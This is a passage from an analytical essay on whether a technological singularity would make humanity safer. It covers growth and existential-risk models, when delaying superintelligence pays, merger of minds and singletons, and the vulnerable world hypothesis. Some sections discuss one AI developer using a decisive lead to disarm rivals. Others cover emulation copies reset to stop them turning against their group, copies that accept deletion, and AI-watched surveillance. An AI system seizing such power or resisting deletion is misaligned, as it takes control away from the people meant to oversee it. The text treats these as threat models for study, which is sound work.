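*C* is the economy's total consumption, and *H* is its total output of safety goods, such as locks on nuclear weapons and protective equipment in laboratories. The constant *δ̄* sets the overall level of risk. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and *β* measures how strongly safety goods lower it. With *ε* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.3, doubling consumption alone raises risk by 32 per cent, while doubling safety goods as well limits the rise to 7 per cent.

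If *ε* is larger than *β*, a society that always spends the same share of its resources on safety therefore faces rising risk as its economy grows. Aschenbrenner thinks *ε* probably is larger, because risk seems to have risen over the past century even though the share spent on safety also seems to have risen. He admits that he found no good data on safety spending.

The share can change as people get richer, because extra consumption is worth less to someone who already has a lot. Another parameter, *γ*, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If *γ* is 1.5 and consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth about a third as much. Being alive to enjoy that consumption, however, is worth more. In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, a person consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. With *γ* = 1.5, his formula implies that someone consuming four times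 as much would value a year of life at $800,000, ten times as much. So richer people will give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid dying, and workers and scientists move into safety.

Aschenbrenner finds that the chance of lasting survival depends on the following conditions.

| Condition | Risk in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| *ε* below *β* | Falls to zero | Above zero |
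| *ε* moderately above *β*, *γ* above 1 | Falls to zero | Above zero |
| *ε* moderately above *β*, *γ* at most 1 | Stays at a constant level | Zero |
| *ε* far above *β* | Grows whatever society does | Zero |

How far *ε* can exceed *β* before catastrophe becomes certain depends on research. Population growth raises risk by enlarging the economy, but it also supplies more scientists, who improve safety. Let *q* be the long-run percentage growth in output per person for each 1 per cent of population growth. If (*ε* − *β*)/*β* is greater than *q*, risk keeps growing even when nearly everyone works on safety. Estimates of *q* run from 0.5 to 2. If *q* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.75, any *β* below 0.5 would mean certain catastrophe, a case Aschenbrenner calls surprisingly possible.

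Most studies put *γ* above 1, which favours the hopeful case. Aschenbrenner simulates this case with a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent a century. Risk starts low, keeps rising for some time after the present, then falls as safety overtakes consumption. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution that rises as poor countries industrialise and falls once they are rich. The simulation is only an illustration, because most of its parameters are unknown. Like Thorstad's model, it leaves out permanent tyranny.

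Clancy finds some support for the mechanism in rich countries. Health takes a growing share of spending and research, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But this spending mostly protects the people who pay for it, or their fellow citizens. Protection from extinction benefits everyone in the world, including those who pay nothing, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

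Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the cause of existential risk, which he argues comes mainly from technology. He also objects to its assumption that society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety, because real societies do not.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer the first objection with a new model in which technology raises risk directly. Society can lower that risk by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible, through bans or spending on safety. As before, risk can rise and then fall, and there is a chance of lasting survival only if *γ* is above 1. When *γ* is exactly 1, risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow for lasting survival.

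The new model also makes the demanding assumption that risk would fall if people kept consumption at its present level and put everything they gained from new technology into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt this assumption because, without it, catastrophe is certain unless consumption shrinks towards zero. That is a fair reason to study the case, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true. If anyone could make a lethal virus from published instructions, for example, safety might be unattainable no matter how much people spent on it.

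The objection about optimal choices remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite work arguing that policy on existential risk is far from optimal. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier model, one participant points out that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". A richer country may be willing to spend more on its own safety but still think a more dangerous weapon is the best way to get it. This would be especially damaging in a singularity, when a small lead in technology might decide who holds power.

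### Whether faster growth lowers total risk

If risk will fall once technology is advanced enough, getting there sooner might be safer. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels that carry a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. At the present pace this takes a century, and the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. At twice the pace it takes fifty years, and the total risk is about 5 per cent. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at either speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that as long as risk depends only on the level of technology, speeding up all technology together can lower total risk but cannot raise it.

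Stopping is the worst choice in this model because humanity then stays at a dangerous level of technology forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again, and if that happened enough times, one standoff would end in catastrophe.

When society also responds optimally, speed helps in another way, because people who expect a richer future are more careful now. The effect can be small. In one simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of lasting survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that by only about 0.7 percentage points.

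The result changes if safety does not speed up with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve on a fixed timetable while technology makes the world more dangerous. If technology grows slowly enough, humanity has some chance of lasting survival. If it grows faster on the same policy timetable, that chance falls to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a similar situation, in which AI speeds up technology but institutions still move at human speed. So the general argument for growth is not very reassuring about a singularity, unless AI also speeds up the making and enforcing of policy.

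The effect of speed also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference to the total, as with the ten inventions squeezed into a decade. If doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, the transition takes half as long but the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that even then, faster growth can lower risk under good policy, but only to the extent that one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses is one such measure, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

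A revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about the paper, explains that the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation raises the danger more than proportionally. So even if zero growth is unsafe, a singularity that compresses a century of progress into a decade could still be too fast.

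### When waiting a year is worth it

Delaying superintelligence alone would give researchers more time to make it safer, but humanity would have to face other dangers for longer without its help. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the two effects. Its author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point.

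The paper uses Ord's estimates, which put all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent a year. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each add about 1 in 1,000 per century. The existential risk from all these dangers is roughly 0.003 per cent a year, so a year's delay removes hundreds of times more risk than it adds.

Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, provide the strongest case for hurrying, but on Ord's figures the case against hurrying is still stronger. He puts total existential risk by 2100 at one in six, as *High risk, low reward* reports, and risk from AI at about 10 per cent. That leaves around 7 per cent for everything else, or less than 0.1 per cent a year.

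The paper concludes that hurrying makes sense if each year of waiting brings more than about 1 per cent of other risk. On its own numbers, the threshold should be nearly twice as high. If AI risk falls from 50 per cent to 49, the chance of surviving the transition rises from 50 per cent to 51, a relative gain of 2 per cent. Waiting therefore pays as long as the other risk in that year is below about 2 per cent. In general, if AI risk would fall from *a* to *b* during a year in which the other risk is *h*, waiting improves the odds when

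(1 − *h*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*

The best date depends on how soon alignment research runs into diminishing returns. Suppose AI risk starts at 50 per cent and each year of work removes a tenth of what remains. If non-AI risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should wait 38 years, by which time AI risk would be below 1 per cent. If non-AI risk is 1 per cent a year, it should wait only 17 years and accept an AI risk of about 8 per cent.

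A delay that would reduce risk in theory can fail to do so in practice. Careful developers might stop while careless ones continue, and computing hardware could accumulate during the pause, making progress more sudden when it resumes. The paper lists both war and surplus hardware as things that could raise AI risk. If delay made superintelligence no safer, no benefit would offset the extra year of exposure.

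The calculation also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risks. If it would remove only half of that risk, waiting a year would add only half as much danger, because humanity would face the other half either way. The case for hurrying is therefore weaker for anyone who doubts that a singularity would make the survivors safe.

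## Whether a singularity would join humanity into one entity

A common argument that a singularity would make the survivors safe is that it would turn humanity into one entity. "One entity" can mean very different things. Many minds might join into a single mind (a merger of minds). People might join with machines, through brain implants or by becoming software, but remain separate individuals. Or one agency might come to govern everyone (a singleton).

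Any of these could happen without the others. A world republic could govern billions of people without implants, and there could still be two hundred rival states if everyone had a computer in their brain. Even a mind formed from every human being would not be a singleton if independent AI systems could defy it. So an argument that people will join with machines, for example, does not show that anyone will govern the world.

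### Merger of minds

The idea that humanity is converging on a single mind is older than the internet. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, called the process planetisation. His essay *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, dated December 1945, argues that people have ever more contact with one another because they keep multiplying and travelling further on the closed surface of the Earth. He thought even the world wars had bound nations together, by moving whole armies between hemispheres and putting airfields on remote Pacific islands.

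Teilhard argued that contact between people would lead to a shared mind because he believed that consciousness grows with complexity throughout nature. Without such a law, contact might produce only a crowded planet. Molecules had combined into cells and cells into animals with brains, and he expected people to combine in the same way. He thought education already gave them a collective memory and fast communication was becoming "a generalized nervous system". The result would be "a single living subject", though he insisted that people would become more individual, because sympathy would replace compulsion.

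He thought this outcome was as certain as the Earth eventually becoming uninhabitable. But his evidence is mostly about contact between people, and he admitted that people had never detested one another more than they did then. His argument from the Earth's closed surface also fails once people can leave the Earth. And if everyone remains a distinct person, as he promised, it is unclear in what sense there would be only one mind.

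The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposes a more modest version. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he describes a "global brain", the network of all people and the computers and stores of knowledge that connect them. This network can solve problems and make decisions, but nobody controls it. Wikipedia shows how this might work. Someone leaves an article incomplete, a stranger notices and fills the gap, and a third person corrects the addition, all without a central plan. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) argues that the superhuman intelligence of a singularity will be spread across people and their tools in this way rather than concentrated in one AI system.

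This merges minds only figuratively, since the writers of an encyclopedia keep their own thoughts and aims. Heylighen reports that the computer scientist Valentin Turchin went further and predicted that people would connect their nervous systems directly to form a global "superbeing", much as single cells once joined to form animals.

Evolution has produced such transitions, but only rarely, because free riders can exploit a group without contributing to it. Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism, meaning an organism made up of other organisms. He suggests that shared culture could solve the free-rider problem, because members of a group press free riders to conform, and groups with more cooperative rules outcompete the rest. However, competition between groups requires several groups. As they merge into one worldwide group, fewer rivals remain to outcompete it if it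 becomes less cooperative, so the process may weaken as it gets close to uniting everyone.

Software minds could join more directly. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, points out that a million machines can pool their memories and processing to become one, then separate again. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers, could share memories and personality traits so easily that they would merge into a hive mind.

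Two people would become one mind only if their memories and desires fed into a single decision-making process. If they merely remembered both of their lives, they could still disagree about what to do next. Kurzweil's machines can also separate again, so a merger need not be permanent.

In the short forum post *Closer to One*, amelia (2025) suggests that a superintelligence would want to merge with people to gain their memories, and that merged minds would outcompete people who merely copied themselves. With enough mergers, the number of minds might come close to one. But amelia also hopes that people would be free to refuse. If one in a thousand of eight billion people refused, eight million separate minds would remain. Copying also counteracts merging, because each copy adds back the one mind lost when two merge.

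Humanity would become one mind only if someone invented a way to join minds and nearly everyone accepted it or had no choice. The joined minds would also have to stay together and stop making independent copies. A singularity might supply the technology, but it is much less clear why the other conditions would follow.

### People and machines

Some philosophical work on the singularity distinguishes four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligent machines, and joining with the machines is only one of them.

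| Outcome | What happens to humans | What kind of unity is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | They die out | Machines might form a singleton without them |
| Isolation | They live apart from the machines, perhaps in a virtual world | One agency might govern both worlds |
| Inferiority | They share a world with far more capable machines | Machines might govern everyone |
| Integration | They become superintelligent through enhancement or uploading | People join with machines but may remain separate minds |

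Integration is attractive because the alternatives leave people dead, cut off or outclassed, but that does not make it likely. Outcomes could also differ between people, with some uploading themselves while others stay biological and live apart.

Integrating people with machines need not connect them to one another. In one imagined method of uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, then moves on to the next until the whole brain has become a computer. If consciousness depends on the brain's organisation and not on its biology, the person may survive this process, but the result is still a single mind.

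The same is true of most of what Kurzweil predicts. He wants to combine the knowledge in human brains with the speed and capacity of machines, until nobody can tell one from the other. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects the singularity to come when brain–computer interfaces add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. This would change what each person is made of. He also warns that a singularity would make people better able to act on their destructive inclinations, which is most worrying if they still have conflicting aims.

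In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman is more explicit about why merging might bring peace. He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so humans and AI should become "one team" whose members care about one another. He thinks the merge has already begun, since phones and social media direct what people do and feel. He says it could later involve electrodes in the brain or just close friendship with a chatbot.

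But none of these technologies would make people a team. Neighbours with identical implants can still want the same piece of land. People who use their chatbots to argue with each other's chatbots may become closer to a machine without becoming closer to each other. Altman ends by calling for worldwide coordination, which would have to come from something other than the implants.

The implants may not all come from one company. The Debrief article *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* describes Altman's brain–computer company as a direct rival to Elon Musk's Neuralink. Competing implants could still share technical standards, as phones do, but phones let people communicate without joining them into one entity.

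Access is another difficulty. Many technologies began as luxuries and became cheap, so Torres is too confident that the rich would never let everyone else join them in the cloud. But people could be excluded without anyone planning it. If the first people to merge became far more capable than the rest within a few months, they could be in charge before the price fell. All of humanity would join with machines only if the technology reached people quickly, worked without destroying the person, and was acceptable even to those who now dislike the idea, and the result could still be eight billion separate people.

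### Copies that act as one

Minds could also act together without merging if they were copies of one another. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, software models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

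Suppose an accountant is at her sharpest for one hour on a Tuesday morning. An employer with an emulation of her could save its state at that moment and start a fresh copy whenever there was an hour of work to do. The employer would delete each copy when it finished and run another on the same computer, so every hour of work would come from an accountant at her peak. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times as productive, but only if they don't resist deletion.

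In a competitive market, that willingness would spread. Owners could keep making emulations until wages fell to the cost of running one. A group that produced even slightly more could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insisted on their own survival could no longer afford it.

It might be easy to find minds willing to be copied and deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey did not ask about being one of many copies, and people who accept the view might still refuse to be deleted. But one productive and willing person would be enough, because the developer could copy that person billions of times.

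The copies would soon begin to differ because they would have different experiences. Shulman proposes replacing each one with a fresh copy of the saved state before its values can change much. Suppose a billion copies each have a one in a million chance per day of turning against the group. With daily replacement, there would be about a thousand rebels at a time. Without replacement, there would be about 3.6 million after ten years. Replacement also erases what the copies have learned. To keep a lesson, the group has to save a new state that includes it and test that state's loyalty again.

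Such a group could be far more united than any present government or army without its members merging their minds. Much of the argument also applies to AI systems, if people can copy, test and delete them in the same way.

But there could be several such groups, and their internal unity might make war between them more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had built new computers, so it would have much less reason to hold back. In his account, competition would lead to a world dominated by superorganisms unless some form of global government restrained that competition.

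### One agency over everyone

Most arguments that unity would bring safety need only this kind of government. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton's supreme agency as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation and the allocation of land.

This definition is broad. A singleton could be a democracy or a dictatorship, and its citizens could pursue conflicting goals, as they do in liberal states. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and that people hardly noticed in daily life. Bostrom describes several ways a singleton might form.

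| Route | How a singleton would form | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | One group gains a technological advantage and stops others from catching up | The lead is large enough, and the group uses it in time |
| World government | States or their citizens create a common authority | The authority can overrule the strongest members |
| Converging values | All sufficiently advanced people or cultures adopt the same goals | The goals do not set their holders against one another |
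| Self-enforcing code | People who follow a moral code favour others who follow it | Followers can recognise outsiders, and joining pays |

For advanced minds to join into one entity, they would have to agree about what the world should be like, including who gets what. Agreeing on the facts would not be enough, and neither would having the same ambition. Two rulers who each want their own country to be supreme have the same ambition, and they fight because of it.

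A self-enforcing code could spread without a central authority. Suppose a trade is normally worth 10 to each person, but followers of the code offer outsiders terms worth only 6. Following the code reduces a person's gain from each trade by 1. An outsider loses 4 in every trade with a follower, so joining is worthwhile once more than a quarter of the population has joined. Each new member then makes joining more worthwhile for the remaining outsiders. If followers recognise only half of the outsiders they meet, the average loss is 2, and joining isn't worthwhile until more than half the population has joined. If they recognise fewer than a quarter, it is never worthwhile. Even a code that spread this way would coordinate the whole world only if it required enough of people, and a universal rule against lying, for instance, would not.

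Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks this is more likely than not. His evidence includes the growth of human societies from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He also expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make central control easier. If problems that only a singleton can solve become more obvious, people may want one, especially after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

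The historical trend towards larger organisations is weaker evidence for a future singleton than it looks, because the number of independent countries has risen since 1945 as empires broke up. The United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193, but even after two world wars, governments did not give it the power to tax their citizens or force its most powerful members to disarm. It is therefore far from a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

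The hypothesis is that a singleton will "eventually" form, so it would be true even if that happened ten thousand years from now. Someone can therefore accept it and still doubt that a singularity would produce a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that people might resist successfully if the drawbacks of creating a singleton outweighed the benefits.

### Whether one developer could win

A singularity would lead most directly to a singleton if one developer got far ahead of the rest. The size of its lead would depend on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and everyone's capabilities grow at the same rate. If capabilities double every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If they double every two weeks, the leader is 13 doublings ahead, and so about 8,000 times as capable.

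Fast growth also magnifies small differences in pace. Shulman writes that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks or less. If one country's economy doubled every two weeks and an equally large rival's every three, the faster one would be about 400 times as large after a year. If they doubled every twenty and thirty years instead, the faster one would be about 1 per cent larger after a year.

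To use a lead this large, the leader would still have to be able and willing to disarm its rivals or block their progress before they caught up. Rivals might steal the leader's software, which could quickly erase an advantage of months. They might also have nuclear weapons, and an economy 400 times as large would not guarantee that the leader could stop a missile.

The present situation does not obviously favour a single winner. Torres reports that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years. If they are right and their own companies build it, several developers could succeed at about the same time. Torres also quotes Altman's more recent view that "the singularity happens bit by bit". A slow takeoff with close competitors would probably leave several powers, and unity would then depend on an agreement among them.

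Shulman describes how copied minds could make such an agreement enforceable. Two countries that distrust each other would each contribute copies of emulations they trust to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside a tamper-protected program whose code everyone could read, and they could search anywhere for forbidden weapons. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. To protect other secrets, inspectors could send only short public messages, and after each inspection the program would restore them to an earlier saved state so that they forgot what they had seen. If enough countries joined, the system could grow into a singleton.

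Bostrom points out that as more of life moves onto computers, encryption could make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control. Encryption hinders spying more than inspections by consent, because a country can give inspectors the keys to its computers. But the keys don't help with computers the inspectors don't know about. For Shulman's scheme to work, the great powers would have to agree to it while each was still strong enough to refuse, and hiding a dangerous project would have to be harder than finding one.

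### How distance limits unity

All these kinds of unity become harder to maintain as civilisation spreads out, because no known signal can travel faster than light. Kurzweil mentions hints of a way around this limit but calls the idea highly speculative. Signal delays also matter more to minds that think faster. Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a million times as fast as people do now, to whom a second would feel like more than eleven days.

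| Distance | Time for a message and reply | How long this feels at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 30 days |
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 11 years |
| Earth to the nearest star beyond the Sun | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |

A merger of minds would be the hardest kind of unity to spread over a large area. Kurzweil puts the speed of signals in the brain at about 100 metres per second, roughly a three-millionth of the speed of light. Light can travel 450 kilometres in the time a signal takes to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, so a mind 450 kilometres wide that used light-speed signals could think at human speed with no more internal delay than a person has. If it thought a million times as fast, it could be only 45 centimetres wide without increasing the delay relative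 to its thoughts. Nobody knows how much delay a single mind could tolerate, and it could do much of its thinking locally. But the more independently its distant parts think, the more they resemble separate minds that exchange messages.

A singleton could cover a larger area, because its members need only obey the same authority or share the same goals. Direct control would still be slow. If a settlement four light years away rebelled, the government on Earth would learn of it four years later, and its response would take at least another four years to arrive. Copies that reset themselves to the same saved state could stay loyal without messages from Earth. But they would face local conditions that nobody foresaw, and what they learned would give them reason to change the saved state. Two settlements that changed it separately could gradually diverge.

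Bostrom allows for several singletons in the universe if they are too far apart to affect one another. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A settlement could be near enough to threaten Earth but too far away for Earth to govern. Shulman therefore thinks that emulations would have to solve the problems of creating a singleton before they dispersed into space. No one could overtake a ship that left earlier at close to the highest achievable speed, so its passengers would not have to join.

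## Whether one entity would be safer than many

Having one entity instead of many would make people safer only if it removed more danger than it created. Bostrom bases his case for a singleton on every singleton's ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off than if they had acted together.

Arms races are an example of a danger a singleton would avoid, because it would have no outside rival to fear. Suppose two states could each destroy the other. The one that struck first would lose 10 per cent of its people to retaliation, and the other would lose everyone. A government that only wanted to keep its people alive would strike once it thought the chance of being attacked was above 10 per cent. Its rival can do the same calculation, so each has reason to fear the other even if neither wants anything the other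 has.

Bostrom expects similar trouble in space. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, rival colonists would burn up the resources they were racing to claim. Competition could also change what people are like. Minds that care about friendship or music may disappear, without anyone choosing that, if they are outnumbered by minds that put all their resources into copying themselves. A singleton could prevent this by changing the rules so that endless copying no longer gave an advantage.

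A divided world does solve some of these problems. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the superpowers built up about 70,000 warheads between them, and decades of fear led to only limited disarmament.

A world government might not end war either. A reader of *Singleton*, a LessWrong post on the risks and benefits of world government, objects that wars between states would probably become conflicts between groups within one state. Countries already have civil wars, secessions and terrorism. Bostrom's definition avoids this objection by requiring that a singleton be able to prevent internal threats, but this makes a singleton much harder to create than a world parliament.

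### Technologies that could ruin a divided world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a more general argument for strong global governance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people cannot put back a ball they have drawn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck.

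An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people alive today would. Governments could ban glass, but broken pieces would lie around for decades, and any physics student might rediscover the method.

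The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

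| Kind of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What could protect civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Extremely reliable policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive weapon | A safe first strike | Global governance that can disarm states |
| Many people each do a little harm | Much worse global warming | Rules that every state has to enforce |
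| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution, though coordination alone would not help |

A singleton could help with the first three, but the last would remain even if everyone cooperated perfectly, because they would all wrongly believe the benefits outweighed the risks.

Moderately good policing would do little to reduce the risk from small groups. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One user might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of nearly four factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the number needed to devastate civilisation lies between half the original number and all of them. If every factor of ten is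 equally likely, the chance of that is about 8 per cent. By the same calculation, police who stopped nine attackers in ten would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

Bostrom therefore considers a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He also warns against waiting until a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would have days or even hours to respond, but the surveillance system would take years to build.

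The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that such control might create some of the people it was meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who want to destroy civilisation. A novel is weak evidence for this, but the effect could matter. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attackers but made ten times as many people want to attack, a tenth as many would get through as before, instead of a hundredth.

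Ćirković also proposes that researchers map the possible technologies in advance, so that society could identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. Such a map would help regulators, but attackers could also use it to learn what to build. And someone would still have to stop every country from pursuing the forbidden research, which is the problem Bostrom wants global governance to solve.

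Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe. The death of 15 per cent of the world's population would count, as would the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. So the world could be vulnerable in his sense and still face little risk of extinction.

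In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) applies a similar idea to superintelligence. He expects researchers eventually to discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which an ordinary person or small group could do catastrophic damage, and he thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery. Even a perfectly obedient system could give a doomsday cult such a recipe. Some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technology people had, and then the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to them. Nielsen presents this mainly as a judgement about how much undiscovered potential the physical world has, and admits that other thoughtful people have the opposite intuition.

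Even if the hypothesis is true, Bostrom's argument supports only the power to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation and to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, not a government that runs everything. Even less power may be enough to control some dangers. For example, if a few closely monitored companies made DNA to order, nobody else would need the machines that make it. But a body strong enough to disarm any state could probably take over other powers too, so its limits would depend largely on its own restraint.

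### What is lost without outsiders

When one state among many fails, other states can limit the damage. Bostrom points out that they may overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers an example to follow. He adds that if a singleton fails, there are no other states to do this.

It is hard to know how much outside pressure has mattered. *Singleton* discusses whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and concedes that it might have done so faster. The communist governments of eastern Europe might have lasted longer if their people had had nowhere to flee. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states have to expose future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind their rivals. A world government would have no rivals to keep up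 with. Isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan are a poor guide to a democratic singleton, because none of them was a large modern democracy.

Some of this correction comes from the same rivalry that causes arms races. A government afraid of falling behind may reform its economy, but it may also build more dangerous weapons. A singleton would lose both effects. Correction through emigration and example requires only that different societies exist. A bad singleton could close down any region whose success embarrassed it, but Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately preserve such variety.

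Hanson adds that a competent world government could be more dangerous than an incompetent one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that he had long worried that a world government might decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the settlement of space, but he thought present forms of government were too incompetent on that scale to last long. He is more worried about futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals, while cultural change slowly shrank humanity towards extinction. If he is right, AI that made governments more competent would also make a harmful world government more likely to last.

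### Separate failures and shared ones

The choice between one entity and many depends partly on whether disasters happen separately. Suppose there are *n* independent communities, and each has a chance *q* of being lost in a century. There is also a chance *c* of a common-cause failure that destroys them all together. The chance of losing everyone is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

If there are five communities, *q* is 10 per cent and *c* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of losing all five separately is one in 100,000. The total risk is about 0.101 per cent, and 99 per cent of it comes from the common cause. Adding five more communities would reduce the total by about a hundredth, whereas halving *c* would nearly halve it.

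War between the communities is one possible event that could destroy them all. A singleton could remove that risk, but a mistake by the singleton could also destroy everyone. Suppose the chance of such a mistake destroying everyone is 0.5 per cent a century, and asteroids and other shared dangers add 0.05 per cent with or without a singleton. Whether five communities would be safer under a singleton then depends on how likely they are to destroy one another.

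| World | War that destroys everyone | Failure of the singleton | Other shared causes | Total risk per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided, war fairly likely | 2% | none | 0.05% | 2.05% | 13% |
| Divided, war unlikely | 0.05% | none | 0.05% | 0.10% | 90% |
| Under a singleton | none | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.55% | 58% |

With these invented figures, the same singleton could cut the risk to about a quarter or raise it more than fivefold. A singleton makes people safer only if it removes more risk of war than it adds through its own failures.

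The last column also assumes that survivors re-establish any lost communities by the start of the next century. Without this rebuilding, the chance that any of the five communities in the peaceful divided world would survive 10,000 years is only about 1 in 8,000. Separate communities therefore provide lasting protection only if they can rebuild one another, which requires some cooperation even without a singleton.

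A singleton could also do harm by making its communities alike. If they all relied on the same software or the same vaccine, one flaw could destroy them all. In the extreme case, where every local failure happened everywhere at once, five communities would be no safer than one, and the total risk would be about 10 per cent.

Adding communities has done no harm so far, but it can if each one is able to destroy the others. Suppose each independent community has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of destroying everyone, as well as a 10 per cent chance of being lost on its own.

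| Independent powers | Chance that one destroys everyone | Chance that all are lost separately | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1% | practically nil | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | practically nil | 9.5% |

With these figures, three powers would be safest, because a single power would have no backup and a hundred would leave too many people able to end everything. The safest number would be lower if weapons were more destructive and higher if local disasters were more frequent.

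A singleton might get the benefits of both if it kept five separate communities and was the only power able to destroy them all. If its chance of doing so were 0.1 per cent, the total risk would be about 0.101 per cent, lower than any figure in the table. This is a good argument for a singleton that leaves its communities different and self-sufficient, but not for one that makes them alike. It also holds only if the singleton would fail no more often than any other power.

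### What a merger would remove

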